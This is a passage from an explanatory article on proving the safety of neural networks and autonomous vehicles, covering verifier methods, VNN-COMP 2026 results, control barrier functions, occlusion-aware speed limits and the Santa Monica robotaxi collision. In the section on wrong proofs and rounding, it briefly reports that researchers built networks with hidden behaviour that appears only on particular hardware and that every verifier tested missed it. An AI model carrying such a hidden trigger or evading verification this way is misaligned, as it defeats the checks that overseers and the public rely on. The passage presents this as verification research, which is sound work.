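y = 0.3 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x)

Suppose x is a sensor reading between 0.4 and 0.6, and the device brakes whenever y is positive. The engineer wants to prove that it brakes for every reading in this range. Testing 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 gives y = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so the device brakes at all three, but the readings in between remain untested.

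*Interval bound propagation* pushes the whole range through the network one operation at a time. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and its ReLU between 0 and 0.2. The same is true of 1 − 2x. In the worst case both neurons equal 0.2, so

y ≥ 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

This bound is correct, but it does not prove that y is positive. The worst case it allows is impossible, because whenever one neuron is positive, the other is zero. Interval arithmetic loses this information by treating the two neurons as unrelated.

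*Linear relaxation* keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the line is 0.5z + 0.1. Substituting the two sums for z gives ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ x − 0.4 and ReLU(1 − 2x) ≤ 0.6 − x. Adding these inequalities cancels x and shows that the two ReLUs total at most 0.2, so y ≥ 0.1, which is the true minimum of y.

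*Branch and bound* reaches the same result with intervals alone, by splitting the range at x = 0.5. On the left half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first neuron is zero. The second neuron is at most 0.2, so y ≥ 0.1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the right half. The two halves cover the whole range, so y ≥ 0.1 everywhere.

Linear relaxation succeeded without a split here, but often it does not. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build difficult test problems from pairs of neurons such as

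ReLU(s + 0.2) − ReLU(s), with s between −1 and 1.

The difference is never negative, because the first neuron always receives the larger number. To bound it from below, a verifier needs a line under the first neuron and a line over the second. The line over the second is 0.5s + 0.5. The line under the first can be a(s + 0.2) for any slope a from 0 to 1, and the best choice, a = 0.5, gives a bound of only −0.4. Splitting at s = 0 lets the verifier prove that the difference is never negative, because for positive s the difference is exactly 0.2, and for negative s the second neuron is zero and the first is at least zero.

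The leading verifiers combine these methods. They compute linear bounds for the whole set of inputs and stop if the bounds prove the property. Otherwise they look for a counterexample, and if they find none, they split the problem and start again on each part. They can split the range of an input, or they can split on a neuron, with one case where its output is zero and another where it is positive.

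Given enough time, this procedure gives an answer for any ReLU network, at least in exact arithmetic, but it can take too long. With 50 undecided neurons, each of which could be zero or positive, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Good bounds rule out most of them early, but the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Troxell and colleagues found that when the output was sensitive to only a few inputs, the share of undecided neurons had little effect on how often verifiers ran out of time. A network that processes camera images has thousands of inputs or more.

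### Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can also train a network to make its properties easier to prove. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds, although often weak on ordinary networks, can become tight if the network is trained for it. In this method, called *certified training*, they computed an upper bound on the network's worst error over all allowed changes to a training image, then adjusted the weights to lower that bound. The network learned to classify images in a way that could be confirmed with simple intervals.

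Current results appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on a yearly contest between verifiers. The table covers six networks trained with a later method of this kind. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. A change of 2/255 means each colour value may move by up to two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer.

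| Images, allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
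| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified training greatly reduces accuracy. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but a network certified to tolerate changes of 8/255 misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images. A pedestrian detector that lost this much accuracy would probably cause more injuries through ordinary mistakes than it prevented by resisting noise. The certified share may also be much lower for some groups of people than the average.

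The wide CIFAR-10 network looks less robust than the normal one at 2/255, but this may be because the verifier, which had 1,000 seconds per image, ran out of time on 14.33% of the wide network's images. If all those images were robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.61% of images and the normal one on at most 72.62%. This doubt doesn't arise at 8/255, where the verifier ran out of time on little more than 1% of images. Most of the images it didn't prove robust there were misclassified or had real counterexamples.

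### Guarantees from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* works for networks of any size because it does not analyse the inside of the network. The device makes many copies of an image, adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Slightly altering the original image has little effect on the vote, because the distributions of noisy copies of the original and altered images largely overlap.

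Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact limit in 2019. Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, receives the answer "stop sign". If someone alters the image by a distance r, the share is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. The answer cannot change while this share is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

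R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The formula is a theorem, but the guarantee is statistical because nobody can classify all possible noisy copies, so the engineer has to estimate p from a sample. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5, and the network classifies all 1,000 sampled copies as "stop sign". If the true share were below 0.9931, a unanimous result would occur less than once in 1,000 attempts. The engineer can therefore claim p ≥ 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives R = 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23. A robotaxi that certified ten images a second would produce 36,000 certificates an hour, and up to about 36 of them could rest on an overestimate of p.

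A radius of 1.23 covers a change in one colour value from darkest to brightest. If the change is spread evenly over an image with 150,528 colour values, each value can move by less than one of 255 brightness steps. Using 100,000 copies would raise the radius to only about 1.91, even if the network gave the same answer for all of them. The car would also have to run its network 1,000 times for each image, and the network would have to recognise signs through heavy noise, which usually lowers its accuracy.

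### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP, the contest that Ladner and colleagues report, has run every year since 2020. The main track in 2026 had 24 sets of problems with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for an undecided instance, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled each set so that the best tool scored 100, which made 2,400 the maximum. These four of the thirteen tools led:

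| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect or missing a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, had also won the previous year, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck was new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code, and it came within 3% of the winner's score.

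The winner solved 94% of the instances, but "solved" includes 1,182 cases in which it showed that the network violates the property. Its results on six of the sets give a better idea of what is possible:

| Problem | Instances | Proved | Violated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera (MetaRoom) | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
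| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, a single instance took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In a 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner often needed about two seconds. Because the networks have only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, one proof can cover a whole region of flight situations. No proof about a camera network in the competition covers a comparable range of situations.

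The object detector is a version of YOLO, a widely used family of networks, with most of the network replaced by a much smaller one. It takes images of 52×52 pixels, while a full high-definition video frame has more than 700 times as many pixels. The property requires that at least one of the detector's boxes still report the same object with enough confidence after small changes to the image.

In MetaRoom, the images change as a camera moves, which is closer to what a robot experiences. But the movements are only about 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. A delivery robot travelling at one metre per second covers that distance in ten microseconds.

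The results for the traffic sign networks are the most worrying for people who share roads with automated cars. The best of the three networks recognised 96% of German signs in ordinary tests, yet no tool proved robustness in any of the 45 instances, and the winning tool found counterexamples in 36. The instances used only three images per network, and the networks have an unusual design that saves memory and energy, so the results may not apply to the networks in actual cars. Still, they show that high test accuracy implies little about robustness.

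The winner also proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, so size alone does not prevent a proof, although some of these properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. Of the 209 instances that it left undecided or got wrong, 206 came from networks that recognise images.

### Wrong proofs and rounded numbers

A bug in a verification tool can make it report a false proof. The organisers of VNN-COMP do not know the right answer for most instances, so they count a proof as correct if no tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances and received full marks for them, while the winner reported 123. ACT may use a method that suits these networks, or it may have a bug. The other tools were unlikely to expose a false proof, because the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples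 that a standard attack can find.

SobolBox, another entrant, samples many inputs and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds stay within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited it with 204 of them as if they were proofs.

Troxell and colleagues addressed this by constructing 225 instances that they could prove robust on paper and running five verifiers on them. Several verifiers reported violations that do not exist, mainly because of rounding, for example when the allowed change was 99.9% of the largest change the network tolerates. In a separate test with networks known to be vulnerable, the researchers found a bug that made a popular verifier report false proofs, which are more dangerous than false reports of violations. The developers have since fixed the bug.

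Even a correct verifier usually proves a property of a slightly different function from the one the device computes, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and the computer in a car rounds. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 but comes out as 0 in single precision, a common number format. The result can also depend on the order of operations, which may change from run to run on a processor that does many additions at once.

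Rounding error should seldom matter for an honestly built network with a comfortable margin. In the example with two neurons, the margin is 0.1 and the rounding error is around a ten-millionth. But Szász and colleagues also built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only on particular computing setups, and every verifier they tested missed it. A manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier it does not fully trust therefore cannot rely on the proof alone.

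One solution is to verify the actual program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. The verifiers left most of them undecided and gave wrong answers for about 3%. Alternatively, a manufacturer could use fixed-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues note that engineers can limit its rounding error in advance.

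### From pixel noise to rain, costumes and blur

The more fundamental problem is the choice of D, because pixel limits do not describe rain, fog or a Halloween costume. Even 8/255 lets each colour value change by only about 3%, and raising ε does not help. At ε = 0.5, the set around every photograph includes the same uniform grey image, so a network that distinguishes a stop sign from a pedestrian cannot be robust around photographs of both. No choice of D helps when a parked car completely hides a child, because the child does not appear in the image.

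Pixel limits also fail to cover most *physical adversarial examples*, which are objects or patterns designed to mislead a network through its camera. Since the late 2010s, researchers have shown that printed patterns on signs or clothing can make a network misread the sign or overlook the wearer. Such a pattern changes a small part of the image a great deal, and it can be designed to work from a range of distances and angles. Some certificates cover any patch up to a chosen size, but a patterned coat may well exceed that size. Fooling one detector does not show that a whole car would fail, since a car may combine cameras with radar or lidar and compare successive images. These measures may prevent a failure, which is a reason to test the whole car, but they do not replace a guarantee.

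To model street conditions more closely, researchers have replaced the pixel limits with a *generative model*, a second network trained to produce realistic changes. For example, it can add rain to a photograph x or remove it, depending on a few numbers z. The engineer connects the generator g to the detector f and uses the verifier to check whether the property holds for f(g(x, z)) for every z in a range. The verifier then searches over only the few numbers in z, and each value of z represents a plausible change.

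VNN-COMP included several problems of this kind. In the simplest, a generator slants handwritten digits. Six tools solved all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding violations in 8. In another, a generator draws the view from an aircraft on a taxiway, given the aircraft's position and angle and two numbers for the surroundings. Nine tools proved 59 of 60 properties of the steering network. In a third, a generator draws camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the tools check whether a network estimates that distance correctly. The best tools found violations in 12 of 21 instances. A violation here could mean that the network estimated the distance poorly or that the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance.

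*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which develops this approach, acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the generator's quality. In the terms of Li and colleagues, the generator's realism is an assumption needed to apply the proof to the real world. If the generator's training photographs contain no wheelchair users in the rain, the proof may not cover them, and the verifier's output would not show this.

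In the most realistic attempt so far, *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) worked with Elbit Systems, the manufacturer of a wildfire detector for aircraft. The detector's network compares two successive infrared images of 25×25 pixels and gives a score for the presence of a new fire. The team checked two properties of the network against 2,011 real backgrounds from flight recordings.

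The first property was that a fire's score should never fall below its starting value as the fire grows to up to twice its original intensity. The verifier proved this for 1,134 backgrounds and found counterexamples for the other 877. The fires in these counterexamples may still trigger an alert, because a score can fall and remain high enough for one. But the counterexamples show that the network often behaves in a way its designers did not intend.

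The second property was that the score stays above the alert threshold for every permitted combination of four quantities: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within a pixel, its intensity, and the sensor's blur. Blur differs slightly between sensors because of how the manufacturer assembles the optics. The manufacturer supplied a formula for the blur, but the verifier could not handle it directly, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the formula.

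| Result for the second property | Backgrounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Violated | 212 | 44 seconds |
| Undecided after 4 hours | 1,251 | – |

In the model, each of the 212 violations is a fire within the permitted range that the classifier would miss. They affect more than one background in ten, and there may be more among the undecided backgrounds. Where the proof failed, the developers are using the counterexamples to identify which backgrounds cause problems and to retrain the network.

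The 548 proofs depend on the imitation of the blur formula. The imitation's errors were smaller than the sensor's noise on the examples that Refaeli and colleagues checked, but they have not yet proved this for all settings. Blur is also a favourable case, because the manufacturer could describe it with a formula and confirm it in the laboratory. Nobody has a comparable formula for the clothes that pedestrians wear or for rain on a street at dusk.

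## Keeping the moving device inside a safe set

Proofs about a neural network cover one input or one set of inputs at a time. But whether a car hits someone depends on how its speed and its distance from them change over several seconds, and each braking command affects what the sensors measure next. A car with a perfect detector can still be going too fast to stop. Control engineers therefore consider the whole loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and try to prove that if the device starts in a suitable state, its controller can keep it out of every forbidden state from then on.

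### Staying inside the set

The *state* x of a device is the list of numbers required to predict, with a model, what the device does next. For a car driving straight towards a stationary person, the distance d between them and the car's speed v are enough. The controller chooses a command u, which here is the car's acceleration and is negative when the car brakes. The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate u.

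The car must not reach the person while it is still moving. It is not enough to avoid that one state, because a car two metres away at 8 metres per second has not hit anyone yet but is certain to. The safe set has to leave out such hopeless states too. The stopping distance shows where they begin:

h = d − vτ − v²/(2a)

Here τ is the delay before the brakes engage and a is the deceleration the brakes can reliably provide. The margin h is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, and the safe set contains every state in which h is at least zero. At 8 metres per second (18 mph), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 2.4 + 6.4 = 8.8 metres to stop.

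A set is *forward invariant* if a device that starts inside it stays inside it. A *control barrier function* is a function h that lets engineers prove this. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, require the following condition throughout the safe set:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often α(h) = kh for a positive constant k. The condition limits how fast the margin h may shrink. The limit tightens as the margin gets smaller, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. If α(h) = kh, the margin after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−kt), so a margin that starts at zero or above never becomes negative.

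For the car, differentiating h gives

ḣ = −v − u(τ + v/a)

Under full braking, u = −a, and the right-hand side becomes aτ, or 1.5 metres per second in the example. The margin grows, so the car always has at least one command that satisfies the condition. This calculation assumes the brakes act instantly and reserves the distance vτ for the delay. A complete proof would include the delay in the equations of motion.

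### Changing a command as little as possible

The barrier function does not steer the car to its destination. A planner proposes a command, and a *safety filter* replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the condition:

minimise (u − u_planner)² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) is an early statement of this approach. The condition is linear in u, which makes the problem easy enough to solve hundreds of times a second. For the car it reduces to an upper limit on acceleration:

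u ≤ (αh − v)/(τ + v/a)

Suppose the planner proposes u = 0 to hold the speed at 8 metres per second. The table gives the limit at several distances for two values of α.

| Distance to the person (m) | Margin h (m) | Limit on acceleration, α = 1 (m/s²) | Limit on acceleration, α = 2 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | 11.2 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| 16.8 | 8.0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 12.8 | 4.0 | −2.1 | 0 |
| 10.0 | 1.2 | −3.6 | −2.9 |
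| 8.8 | 0 | −4.2 | −4.2 |

With α = 1 the filter starts to brake 16.8 metres from the person, and with α = 2 it starts at 12.8 metres. Both settings are safe in the model, but the person would probably prefer the earlier braking. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) offer engineers a similar parameter for industrial machines in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*. They also trained a faster approximation of their filter, but the proof applies only to the exact version.

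*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) states that the first derivative of h must depend on the command u. If an engineer wanted to keep the car two metres away and wrote h = d − 2, the derivative would be −v, which does not contain u, so the filter could not relate braking to safety. The car's h therefore includes its speed.

A filter may also have several constraints that no single command can satisfy. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that show in advance where safety and actuator limits conflict, though only for linear models. Suppose a lorry is so close behind the car that braking harder than 3 metres per second squared would cause a collision, while avoiding a pedestrian ahead requires braking at 4.2. Someone has to decide beforehand which constraint the filter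 should relax, and therefore whether the pedestrian or the passengers bear the risk.

### What each assumption costs in speed

The 8.8-metre figure depends on a perfect distance measurement, good grip, a short delay and a person who stands still. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time. The last column shows how fast the car may go if the person is 8.8 metres away.

| Assumption | Distance needed at 8 m/s (m) | Highest safe speed at 8.8 m (m/s) |
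|---|---|---|
| Original values | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Distance may be wrong by 1 m | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Delay of 0.6 s | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| Person walks towards the car at 1.5 m/s | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| Half the grip | 15.2 | 5.9 |
| All four changes | 24.3 | 3.6 |

Together the four changes add 15.5 metres, which is more than the 12.7-metre sum of their separate effects, because the person has more time to walk towards a car that brakes weakly.

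An engineer who wants to cover all four possibilities must accept less than half the speed. The alternative is to assume good conditions and sometimes be wrong. If the engineer assumes normal grip but the road has only half, a car that starts its emergency stop 8.8 metres from the person reaches them at 5.7 metres per second. If the only error is a distance reading one metre too long, the car reaches them at 3.2 metres per second.

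*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that, under such disturbances, a controller of this kind can still keep the device inside a relaxed version of the safe set. But the relaxed set may include states in which the car has hit someone, so the engineer needs to build a safety margin into h from the start.

### Calculating the set by reachability

With a barrier function, an engineer proposes a safe set and then checks it. *Reachability analysis* calculates where the device can go. The forward version starts from the present state and computes a region containing every state the device could reach in the next few seconds. If this region contains no forbidden state, the plan is safe. The backward version starts from the forbidden states and finds every state from which no command can keep the device out of them. The remaining states form the largest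 possible safe set. The stopping-distance formula is a backward calculation simple enough to do by hand.

For more complicated devices, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does the backward calculation numerically, usually on a grid of states. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points for the car, which has two state dimensions, but a trillion for a device with six.

| | Barrier function | Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Forward reachable sets |
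|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | May leave out states that are in fact safe | Largest safe set, apart from grid errors | Overestimate where the device can go |
| Main cost | Finding and checking h beforehand | Solving the equation on the grid beforehand | Repeating the calculation during the drive |
| More state dimensions | The filter stays fast, but h becomes harder to find and check | Number of grid points grows exponentially | Simple shapes remain manageable but can become loose, especially for nonlinear motion |

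In practice engineers often combine these methods, for example by using forward sets to predict pedestrians and a barrier function to correct the car.

### Learned certificates

Nobody can write down a good h by hand for a device with complicated dynamics, so researchers train neural networks to find one. They also train networks to find *Lyapunov functions*, which prove that a device settles at a target. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the device can take, much as a pendulum loses energy to friction.

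Training a network does not prove that it meets the required conditions. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual loop for training and verification. A learner fits the network to sample states and penalises it wherever the conditions fail. A verifier then searches for a counterexample using the full model of the device, and each counterexample becomes new training data. The loop ends when the verifier proves the conditions or time runs out. An imprecise learner does not invalidate the proof, because the proof depends only on the verifier and the model.

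For a barrier function h, the verifier has to prove that h is at least zero in every permitted starting state, that h is negative in every forbidden state, and that the limit on ḣ holds throughout the safe set. The last condition is the hardest to prove because it involves the network's slope as well as its output. In a ReLU network, the slope jumps whenever a neuron switches between zero and a positive value. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) addresses this with linear bounds like those that verifiers use for image classifiers.

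A certificate also has to hold across the whole state space, which is a much larger set of inputs than in an image problem. Henzinger and colleagues note that the computation needed to find and check a certificate grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and they propose checking only the region just ahead of the device while it runs.

Current benchmarks have far fewer state dimensions than a typical four-legged robot. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) introduced nine control tasks with two to six state dimensions, and the 2026 verification contest that Ladner and colleagues report included them under the name cersyve. One task represents the dynamics of a robot dog with a second neural network, fitted to the dog and its controller, so whether a proof holds for the real dog depends on how well that network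 imitates it. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) handles models with random disturbances and guarantees its conditions over the whole state space, but only for up to five dimensions. A typical four-legged robot has 12 joints, and the positions and velocities of the joints and body make at least 36 state dimensions.

Researchers apply these methods to more complex robots by using simplified models of them. In *OcclusionCBF*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) guided a simulated four-legged robot through a city by treating it as a point with a position and a velocity, a four-dimensional model on flat ground. The proof applies to the point, and extends to the robot only on the assumption that the leg controller makes the body follow the point closely enough.

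### Assuming that somebody is behind the parked car

These calculations cover only people the car has detected. Suppose the car is travelling at 8 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out five metres ahead. The barrier condition did not require braking a moment earlier, but h is now 5 − 8.8 = −3.8 metres. Every command until then satisfied the condition for the people the car had detected.

The cautious solution is to assume that a pedestrian is waiting behind every object big enough to hide one. Let T be the time she would need to get from her hiding place into the car's path. If she sets off when the car is less than vT away, it passes before she gets in front of it. If she sets off earlier, the car has to be able to stop. A steady speed is therefore safe only if the stopping distance fits into vT:

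vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ vT, which gives v ≤ 2a(T − τ)

With the original delay and braking, the speed limit depends heavily on how far the hidden person is from the car's path and how fast she moves:

| Hidden person | T (s) | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m away, walking at 1.6 m/s | 1.25 | 9.5 m/s (21 mph) |
| 2 m away, running at 10 km/h | 0.72 | 4.2 m/s (9 mph) |
| 1 m away, walking at 1.6 m/s | 0.63 | 3.3 m/s (7 mph) |
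| 1 m away, running at 10 km/h | 0.36 | 0.6 m/s (1 mph) |

Halving the grip would halve all four limits. If the street is wide enough, moving one metre further from the parked cars helps much more than most brake improvements could.

Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, simulated a more detailed version. Their car recalculates its limit as it approaches the collision point, where Δs is the remaining distance:

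v < √(τ²a² + 2aΔs) − τa

This is the stopping-distance equation h = 0 solved for v. The simulated car had to pass three large recreational vehicles with 32.5 centimetres to spare, on a street with a 30 km/h speed limit. The researchers assumed a walking pedestrian, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6.5 metres per second squared. They compared the result with the result under extremely pessimistic assumptions, such as black ice and sprinting pedestrians.

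| Assumptions about hidden people | Average speed beside the parked vehicles (m/s) | Time for the whole route (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.33 | 16.8 |
| Moderate | 2.86 | 29.1 |
| Extreme | 0.52 | 76.0 |

Even the moderate assumptions slowed the car below walking pace at each parked vehicle, and they did not cover a running child. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that the formula is unsuitable for driving. They would rather remove the hiding places next to the road, or have the public openly agree that some of these collisions are unavoidable. They also argue that developers should not make this decision alone. Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems, calls the worst-case approach "too defensive", which is reasonable given that the car takes over a minute to pass three parked vehicles. But any assumption short of the worst case leaves some people unprotected, often children, because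 they fit behind small objects and are more likely to run out.

Researchers have found ways to recover some of the lost speed:

- *Smaller hiding places.* A car can use earlier views to rule out some hidden people. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, extended this memory from one camera frame to 20 in eight recorded traffic scenes. The number of possible hidden pedestrians fell by about 22%.
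- *Plans that wait for a better view.* The planner of Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, prepares for the worst case but also takes account of what the car will be able to see in a moment. It can keep going as long as it could still brake after the view opens up.
- *Limits based on risk.* *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) sets the speed by the estimated risk from hidden vehicles. In simulation, crossing an intersection took 1.48 times as long, and the average collision rate fell by a factor of up to 6.14. This is a good exchange, but it gives up the worst-case guarantee.

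Kim and colleagues designed a barrier filter that accounts for people the robot cannot see. Their method marks each hidden region and expands it at the highest speed a hidden obstacle could move. It then simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as steering away, and changes the planner's command only as much as needed to keep that manoeuvre available. The filter took between 1.6 and 4.5 milliseconds per command, while planners that predicted hidden obstacles took between 7 and 187 milliseconds. In a test with real wheeled robots, a wall hid one robot from another. The second robot reacted too late and collided with the hidden one when it used an ordinary filter, but with the new filter it steered away from the wall before the hidden robot appeared, and it reached its goal.

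Their theorem rules out collisions with any hidden obstacle that the prediction covers. But in the most crowded simulations, the filter succeeded in only 86% of trials for a robot that has to turn like a car, and 70% for one that can accelerate in any direction. The other trials ended in a collision or with no permitted command. The theorem assumes that the robot still has a safe backup manoeuvre every time it updates its view, which isn't guaranteed in a crowd of moving obstacles. The program also checks the manoeuvre only at certain moments. These were still the best results of any method that enforced all its constraints strictly, and the simulations were much more crowded than most pavements.

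### The child in Santa Monica

Nyberg and colleagues list three earlier collisions, between October 2023 and April 2024, in which a large vehicle hid another road user from a Waymo car. All three involved only minor injuries. A large vehicle also hid the girl in Santa Monica from the robotaxi that struck her, and the published figures for that collision are detailed enough to check how a lower speed would have changed it.

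According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. At constant deceleration, braking distance is proportional to the drop in the square of the speed, here 17² − 6² = 253. Since √253 is about 15.9, a car that began braking at the same place from just under 16 mph would have stopped before it reached her. If Waymo's figures are right, the car would probably not have hit her at 15 mph, the limit in the school zone it had just left. The brakes may not have acted evenly, but the estimate is otherwise cautious because the contact speed was below 6 mph and a slower car would have travelled less distance before the brakes engaged.

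Waymo's comparison puts an attentive human driver in the same situation, so it mainly compares reactions. It does not show how fast a careful driver would have approached. There were reasons to slow down, including the children nearby and the crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles that NHTSA (2026) notes.

Under the formula for hidden pedestrians, the robotaxi's speed of 17 mph, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, is safe only if a hidden child would need at least 1.06 seconds to reach the car's path. A child running at 10 km/h covers almost three metres in that time. The public accounts do not give the gap between the robotaxi and the vehicles in the opposite lane, but on an ordinary two-lane street it is often smaller than that distance.

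Two existing standards are also demanding. The EU's approval rules require an automated car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstacle. Here, that would have meant hitting the girl at no more than 4.6 mph. Graubohm and colleagues think this requirement is physically impossible to meet in some situations. Mobileye's rules clear a car of responsibility only if its average speed between first seeing the pedestrian and hitting them is lower than the pedestrian's. Assuming it braked evenly, the Waymo car averaged about 11.5 mph, or 5 metres per second, so it would fail this test unless the girl was sprinting. Neither standard decides the California case, but both suggest that braking well is not enough.

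NHTSA writes that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, which had video, describes a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign. The difference matters to the software because a planner that allows for hidden people only behind parked vehicles would treat a queue as ordinary traffic. The girl had also just got out of one of the queuing cars. If the robotaxi's sensors had earlier shown an empty gap between the cars, a method that uses past observations to rule out hidden pedestrians could have wrongly ruled her out.

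The NTSB's account, dated 3 March 2026, is preliminary. NHTSA's investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and includes how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) also opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

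### People who are missing from the calculation

The filter gets its distances from the perception software. If the detector misses a pedestrian who is standing in plain view, the filter has no h for her and passes on the planner's command unchanged. Assuming that people are hidden behind parked cars does not help, because the software records her location as visible and empty. If the software has a longer memory, the mistake may persist after she steps behind something. Nyberg and colleagues explicitly assume that the car detects and tracks everything in its line of sight, and in the simulations of Kim and colleagues every controller received the exact position and velocity of each visible obstacle. The survey by Li and colleagues suggests that many other safety proofs make the same assumption without stating it. An engineer can replace this assumption with a bound on how often perception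 fails, but that bound has to come from data.

The models of human behaviour are also narrow. Nyberg and colleagues guarantee that the car avoids hidden road users who obey traffic rules, so the guarantee may not cover a child who runs across the middle of a block. German law lets drivers trust adults to follow the rules unless they show clear signs of impaired judgement, but does not extend this trust to children. Kim and colleagues assumed that hidden obstacles move at no more than one metre per second, which is slower than most people walk. Assuming a higher speed makes the regions where somebody might be grow faster, and the robot may then find no way through a busy street.

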